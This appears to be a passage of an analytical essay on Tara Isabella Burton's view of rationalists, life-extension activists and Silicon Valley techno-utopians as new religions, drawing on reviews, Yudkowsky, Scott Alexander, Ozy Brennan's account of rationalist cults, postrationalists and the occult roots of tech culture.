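Tuhus-Dubrow accepts that freedom from biological limits has a clear parallel in belief in a soul and an afterlife. But she objects to Burton's claim that techno-utopians see the body as a source of "moral evil". She calls the line clever but thinks the religious idea of evil is out of place there.

She has a good case on vocabulary. Theologians usually keep "moral evil" for the wrongs that people choose to do, and call earthquakes and diseases such as kidney failure "natural evil". A techno-utopian could also regard death as terrible, and pay for research to prevent it, without thinking in terms of evil at all. One young man at RAADfest told Cohen that as a child he had fallen asleep beside an old woman in a nursing home and woken to find her dead. He thought death was unjust and wanted to know whether anyone could avoid it.

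Cohen found a lot of moral judgement among life-extension activists, who blame people when their own bodies fail. He repeatedly heard the sayings "live long enough to live forever" and "every death is a suicide". Bill Faloon, a leading campaigner, showed a RAADfest audience pictures of billionaires who had died that year and said that they had "missed the longevity boat". A man named Randy had spent more than $20,000 on unsuccessful stem cell treatment for his wife's knee. He knew that the treatment had no scientific basis, but he still said that the company had done its best and that his wife's cells were perhaps too old.

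Some immortalists see death as the enemy and anyone who neglects to fight it as a sinner. They don't despise the body. At People Unlimited, a fit body is an outward sign of an immortal self, and many immortalists are suspicious of plans to move minds into computers. Burton was therefore right that some seekers of immortality treat health as a moral matter, but wrong about what they blame. This applies less to cryonicists, who were less open about the idea that the dead are to blame for their own deaths. Rationalists are different again, since nobody chooses to be born with cognitive biases, though Yudkowsky thinks that people ought to work on them.

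### Comfort or discipline

Beck, in the Washington Examiner, thinks the new religions are easier than the old ones. He writes that traditional religion puts people off by insisting that life is hard and that human beings are wicked enough to need redemption. He describes both technological and sexual utopianism as being about "fostering the good life", though his remark that there is no demand for self-sacrifice concerns only the sexual utopians. The reviewer for Patheos, by contrast, sees "personal asceticism" in Silicon Valley but doesn't name any ascetic practices.

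Burton's evidence mostly favours Patheos, at least for the rationalists. Yudkowsky's ordeals and the Solstice songs about death offer little comfort. David Zahl writes in Christianity Today that the Remixed "make very little allowance for healthy self-suspicion" and are convinced of their own goodness. Rationalists are a clear exception, because their main practice is questioning their own thinking.

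The life-extension activists are also disciplined. Cohen met people who took thirty, forty or fifty supplements a day. Membership of People Unlimited costs around $200 a month, and one member, a house cleaner with a modest income, gave more than she could afford. Faloon promoted a trial in which older people received blood from young donors, the kind of treatment that Burton links to Thiel. It cost each participant $285,000. Cohen connects this self-discipline to the Protestant belief that a healthy body reflected a healthy soul.

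Beck suggests asking whether a belief offers people something or demands something from them. These beliefs do both. He could reply that a person who swallows fifty pills to live longer is making an investment rather than a sacrifice, but the same could be said of a monk who fasts in the hope of heaven. The effective altruists at the Solstice, who try to help strangers, come closer to the kind of sacrifice he means.

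### Whether such a faith could order a society

Burton presents techno-utopianism as a possible civil religion, and the reviewer for Patheos asks whether it or its rivals could "actually rule". The reviewer argues that Roman paganism could, because it was about the common good, and citizens who neglected the rites put the whole city in danger. In the reviewer's view, the new faiths are about the self and recognise no value beyond this world, so they have no principle that everyone could accept when interests conflict, and the result would be an endless war of all against all. Wolfe is also troubled to find no explicit call in any of these movements to love one's neighbour or to care for the poor whatever their failings.

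Burton's argument is too hasty about the techno-utopians. Everyone dies, so a cure for ageing would serve the common good as well as almost anything, if everyone could have it. The people at the Solstice also promised to improve the world for later generations, which goes beyond a religion of the self even though it isn't a theory of government.

The groups in Cohen's thesis support the Patheos reviewer better. One RAADfest speaker told the audience that they were the experimental group and everyone else was the control group, who would get sick and die. Faloon said he might turn away people who asked him for help but wouldn't join his study. At People Unlimited, more than thirty members left or had to leave after a quarrel at a week-long event.

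Still, the group has lasted for more than half a century. It survived the death of Charles Brown in 2014, even though it preaches physical immortality. Most members are between 40 and 70 and some are in their nineties, although Wolfe expected the new religions to have little room for old people. By some accounts the movement had about 4,000 followers worldwide in 1992, and about 120 remain in Scottsdale.

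## How have rationalists answered, and how did Burton's view change?

Members of People Unlimited avoid the word "religion" because it reminds them of institutions. Rationalists tend to dislike it because it suggests they believe things without evidence. They have argued about the word for almost twenty years, but hardly ever with Burton. No leading rationalist seems to have published a reply to *Strange Rites*, and the community's best-known answers to the charge, by Yudkowsky in 2007 and Scott Alexander in 2015, predate the book. Christians had also made the comparison before her, for example in Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018).

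### Cult, community or religion

Yudkowsky published *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* on 12 December 2007. He began with a news report alleging that Wikipedia's top administrators had a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. They had reportedly banned one productive user because an administrator thought only a spy would work so hard. Yudkowsky jokingly asked whether a deep moral flaw draws people to the project of organising the world's knowledge, then warned readers about correspondence bias, the habit of attributing people's actions to their character instead of their situation.

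According to LessWrong's summary of the essay, he concluded that neither a good idea nor a commitment to being rational protects a group from becoming a cult. The members are still human, so they have to work to prevent it. This is both a defence and a concession, but it doesn't answer Burton's claim, since a healthy parish has meaning, purpose, community and ritual without being a cult.

Alexander came closer to Burton's subject in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). The programmer Eric Raymond had called environmentalism a religion, with gas-guzzling cars as its sin and recycling as its weekly ritual, and Alexander had seen people say the same of transhumanism, capitalism and Apple. He took the least religious activities he could think of and found that he could describe them as religions too. In his comparison, medicine has priests in white robes and heretics who practise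 alternative medicine, and the rule against stepping in front of buses is a commandment, with holy places (crosswalks) and a terrible punishment for sinners.

This resembles Moringiello's point about the Mets, but Alexander then admits it goes too far. He could imagine a wedding speaker praising a couple's shared passion for social justice, but not for abortion rights. He knew environmentalists whose friends were nearly all environmentalists, but couldn't think of many gun control supporters who lived that way. Some causes clearly offer a whole way of life. Alexander calls this culture, and he thinks the sharp line between culture and religion is largely a Western idea. Shinto, for instance, is less a theory of the universe than a collection of things Japanese people do. He therefore adapts Yudkowsky's title to say that every cause wants to be a community.

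Burton could accept nearly all of this, because her four elements describe much the same thing as Alexander's "culture". They disagree about the word "religion", which Alexander thinks implies magical thinking and blind faith without anyone having to show that they are present. That complaint applies better to a hostile atheist than to Burton, a Christian who doesn't regard religion as a defect. Still, her tone isn't wholly neutral. Stefan Beck, in the Washington Examiner, quotes her as saying that the book is "in large part, about charlatans".

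Alexander also sees a danger in such communities. When people get their friends and their beliefs from the same place, they take evidence against the beliefs as an attack on themselves.

### The groups that went wrong

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an August 2025 article for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that have grown up inside the rationalist community. The most notorious are the Zizians, vegan anarchist transhumanists whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, including the Zizians, a research organisation called Leverage Research, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan is a rationalist and some of the interviewees were Brennan's former partners, so people talked unusually freely, but Brennan was far from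 detached.

Brennan puts part of the blame on the Sequences, the long series of blog posts by Yudkowsky that first drew the community together. Readers come away expecting an art of thinking that will solve their problems and give them a part in deciding humanity's future. According to Brennan, they find ordinary people whose mental techniques are available in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. Brennan thinks many newcomers want to be in a cult, but doesn't think Yudkowsky wants to run one.

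Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs did the damage, though scholars of such groups often treat the doctrine as an excuse and look for the real cause in isolation, threats or lack of sleep. The clearest example is Leverage, whose researchers developed "Connection Theory", a model of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and tried to live by diagrams they drew of their own minds. When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some of them took up bodywork and began to think that mental processes, which they called "demons", at first as a metaphor, could pass from one person to another. Eventually rival factions fought each other with occult rituals, and people had to work around their colleagues' beliefs in magic even to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

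Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had equally grand ambitions and turned out well. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he arrived. In the mornings he told himself that the lightcone (the whole future of the observable universe) depended on his getting out of bed. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

Brennan thinks the difference lay mainly in what people did all day. Groups that wrote software, published papers or built a dome in the desert could see whether they were succeeding, while groups that spent ten hours at a stretch on one another's psychology could not. At Leverage, the teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed saner. Brennan advises rationalists to keep friends outside the community and to distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially those that justify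 hurting someone.

Ten interviews can't show whether rationalists produce more of these groups than other people do, and one interviewee suspected that they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional". But the contrast between Benton House and Leverage is a problem for Burton's scheme. Both gave their members purpose, community and a story about the fate of the world, so she would have to call them about equally religious, and that label would not have helped a newcomer decide which one to join.

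### Does a religious shape make a belief false?

Many people think the comparison with religion discredits what rationalists believe about AI. When chavenet (2023), in *New Woo Review*, linked to one of Burton's later essays on the general web forum MetaFilter, a user asked sarcastically who would have guessed that people who expect an evil AI to torture copies of their minds forever might believe other wacky things. The joke misdescribes the belief, since Yudkowsky's main worry is extinction. A more careful critic could argue that the warning about AI is probably false because it resembles many false prophecies, with a coming end of the world, a few people who understand it and a duty to tell others.

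Alexander's rule about buses has sin and punishment, but buses do kill people. A religious shape counts against a belief only if false beliefs have that shape more often than true ones. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten false alarms about the end of the world produce a community with a mission, and that eight out of ten real dangers do too. Someone who began with a 50 percent probability that a danger was real should then lower it to about 47 percent on seeing such a community. The change is small because people who correctly expected a catastrophe would also band together, quit their jobs and talk about it constantly to their neighbours.

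The many failed prophecies of the end of the world are a better argument, and a good reason to start by giving any new prediction of extinction low odds. But nobody would be left to record a correct one, so any surviving record would contain only failures. Warnings about AI can also be classed with technical forecasts, some of which come true, rather than with prophecies. Brennan points out that rationalists were right about COVID-19 while many others were still saying that masks didn't work. That one success doesn't make them reliable about AI, but it shows that not all their warnings belong with the failed prophecies.

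The religious shape of these beliefs does make the believers' confidence weaker evidence that they are right. A story in which a few clever people save the world is appealing, and would probably attract followers even if it were false. Isolation weakens the evidence further because, as Brennan notes, a person who meets four believers and no critics will soon feel that everyone agrees. A thousand rationalists who fear AI are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand strangers who reached the same view separately. This doesn't weaken the rationalists' reasons, which anyone can check against what AI systems do.

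The comparison with religion also covers people who contradict each other. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanists, rationalists and several related movements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* points out that they apply it both to Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe out humanity, and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will cost lives. Both men assume, among other things, that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But they can't both be right about the danger, and their shared resemblance to religious believers doesn't show which of them is.

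Beck made a related point in his review. He wrote that knowing what makes something a religion doesn't help us in "forming value judgments about it", because beliefs and communities are "only as good as their content and their members". He was writing about value, but the same reasoning applies to truth. One of his examples, the belief that the Earth is flat, is wrong because the Earth is round, regardless of how devoted its believers are.

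### The rationalists who turned to ritual

In "Rational Magic", her spring 2023 essay for The New Atlantis, Burton calls the danger from AI Yudkowsky's "pet concern", but she doesn't argue that it is unreal because the people who fear it look religious. She then asks why some of his readers had left. She had found a loose group, mostly on Twitter, who called themselves postrationalists. They included former rationalists and effective altruists who thought these movements had neglected everything in life that can't be counted. The writer Sarah Perry gave them a motto when she said it is better to be "interesting and wrong" than "right and boring". Some of them meditated or read Tarot cards, and others did "shadow work", a half-psychological, half-spiritual kind of self-examination.

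The essay opens with a young man Burton calls Vogel, a pastor's son from evangelical homeschooling circles. He lost his faith as a teenager, during what he described as "a vision of God being sacrificed on the altar of truth". He moved to Seattle, worked as a janitor, ran a rationalist reading group and practised historical martial arts with people he called "Renaissance Faire, pagan types". He told Burton that reading Nietzsche brought back a sense of beauty he had lost to depression.

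Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". He used to screen potential friends for how much they could help him reduce threats to humanity. Then depression and a stomach illness left him unable to work for years, and he decided that the creative pursuits he had dismissed as irrational were essential to him. He also came to think that intuition helps people find the truth. Another former employee of the centre remembered the most exciting period of his career, but said the movement had made people less vibrant and turned them into a "slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing".

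These accounts complicate Burton's 2020 claim that techno-utopianism could function as a religion. The people she now met had found plenty of purpose in it, and colleagues who shared that purpose, but many had too little beauty, friendship and meaning. By her own criteria, the rationalist movement had been an incomplete religion for them. According to Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer who once worked at the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, rationalists called the resulting hunger "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt, which is often a sign of poor nutrition.

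John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto whom many postrationalists admire, told Burton that rationalists had reduced reason to computation and neglected wisdom. He said people become wise in a long-term community, preferably one with a tradition. Sargeant doubted that postrationalists wanted to commit to such a community. She said they notice that religious people are more satisfied with life and wonder about trying religion "like it's recreational drugs". Burton agrees that postrationalists care more about what spirituality does for them than whether it is true.

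That attitude was less of a break with rationalism than the essay suggests. The people at the 2018 Secular Solstice already wanted the benefits of religion without its claims. Some rationalists who never left the movement think similarly. *Religion for Rationalists*, a 2025 LessWrong post, ends with the opinion that nearly everyone "would be better off if they practiced a religion" and recommends looking for one that fits.

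Burton concludes from her interviews that the optimism of rationalist culture is giving way to "a kind of techno-apocalypticism". By this she means a feeling that civilisation has reached its political and cultural limits and that something weirder has to replace it. She does not mean the fear of a hostile machine. Vogel told her that history feels "both out of control and stagnant" because people can't take part in it.

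A handful of interviews, several with people who had left, can't show how common this feeling was among those who stayed. Yudkowsky had also been warning of catastrophe long before the essay. Many rationalists evidently still believed that people could act. Two years after the essay, Brennan wrote that many of them expected a machine with general human-level ability very soon, and expected it to cause extinction unless somebody made a heroic effort.

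### From new religions to old magic

Burton also found that rationalists and postrationalists share a faith in "human godliness", the belief that people create the world as well as live in it. Her best evidence is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the very long fan novel through which Yudkowsky recruited many of his readers. Its Harry wants to learn the laws of magic "and become a god". Vogel saw the same wish in Nietzsche, the occult and modern rationality. When Burton asked whether he shared it, he declined to answer on the record.

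In *Of memes and magick*, a 2023 essay for Aeon, Burton traces this wish back to the Hermetica, texts probably written in Alexandria in the first centuries CE, which urged readers to make themselves like God through knowledge. Marsilio Ficino translated them into Latin in the fifteenth century. His fellow humanist Pico della Mirandola then retold the story of Adam so that God has no fixed purposes left to assign and lets human beings choose their own. In the early twentieth century, the occultist Aleister Crowley cared more about the magician's will than about knowledge. The "chaos magicians" of 1970s London went further and decided that reality is whatever one can make people believe.

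Burton links Silicon Valley to the counterculture. Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for hippies, wrote, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Mark Pesce, who developed an early programming language for virtual reality, performed a ritual that used four personal computers to represent the watchtowers of the elements. Max More, a leader of the Extropian transhumanists, told his readers to praise Lucifer as a rebel against God.

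Pesce and More are strong evidence for Burton because they used occult language themselves. Elsewhere she relies on resemblances, which are easy to find because she defines magic as manipulating the universe through knowledge that few people have. She admits that this "sounds an awful lot like technology". Chaos magick also fits poorly as an ancestor of the rationalists, because they want to settle disputes by checking them against reality. Burton mostly applies it to advertisers and makers of memes, whom it fits much better.

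Occult origins wouldn't make a belief false, and neither would resembling a religion. Burton includes Isaac Newton in her essay because he spent decades trying to make the philosopher's stone, but nobody rejects his laws of motion for that reason.

In *Strange Rites*, Burton treated witches and engineers as separate cases that shared a distrust of institutions, but she now puts them in one tradition. In The Republic of Letters' *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, she jokes that *Strange Rites*, her later history *Self-Made* and a book about magic are a trilogy on the theology of modern life. She calls that theology "magical transhumanism", the idea that people can become divine by harnessing desire as an energy of the universe. The term covers both teenagers on TikTok who try to wish a text message into existence and investors who hope to live forever.

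Burton has also become more openly critical. In 2019 she left open whether the attempt to overcome human limits was doomed. In the interview she describes *Self-Made* as a warning against prizing choice and desire too highly, partly because people pick up their desires from others and from advertisements. She denies that she wants to return to an older order, and calls it "profoundly anti-human" to define people by caste or class.

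The book about magic now has a title, *Old Gods*. According to The Classical Ideas Podcast (2026), Burton was still working on it on 30 June 2026, and Convergent, part of Penguin Random House, planned to publish it that year. In early December there was no sign that it had been published. Burton intends to show how alchemists, Freemasons and Theosophists shaped the modern idea of scientific progress, and to trace their influence to the revival of the occult in Silicon Valley. If she is right, the techno-utopians' religion isn't new, and the subtitle of *Strange Rites*, *New Religions for a Godless World*, doesn't fit it.

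Burton knows of Pesce's ritual from a 1995 Wired article by Erik Davis. In his book *Techgnosis* (1998), Davis argued that information technology has always had a mystical side. *Cybernetic Esoterica* (Davis and Magnolia, 2026) extends the comparison to people who use AI, whom Burton's essays on Silicon Valley leave out. Nicole Magnolia, who interviewed Davis, describes users who feel that a chatbot puts them in touch with oracles, demons or gods. Davis says he would have predicted this twenty years ago but is shocked by how mainstream it has become.

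These users may be having the kind of experience that Tuhus-Dubrow missed in *Strange Rites*. They don't need to believe in the Singularity or want to live forever, and they may know nothing about the hopes of the people who built the machine. Those people can sell an oracle without believing in it, so the users' faith is little evidence of whether an AI company is religious.
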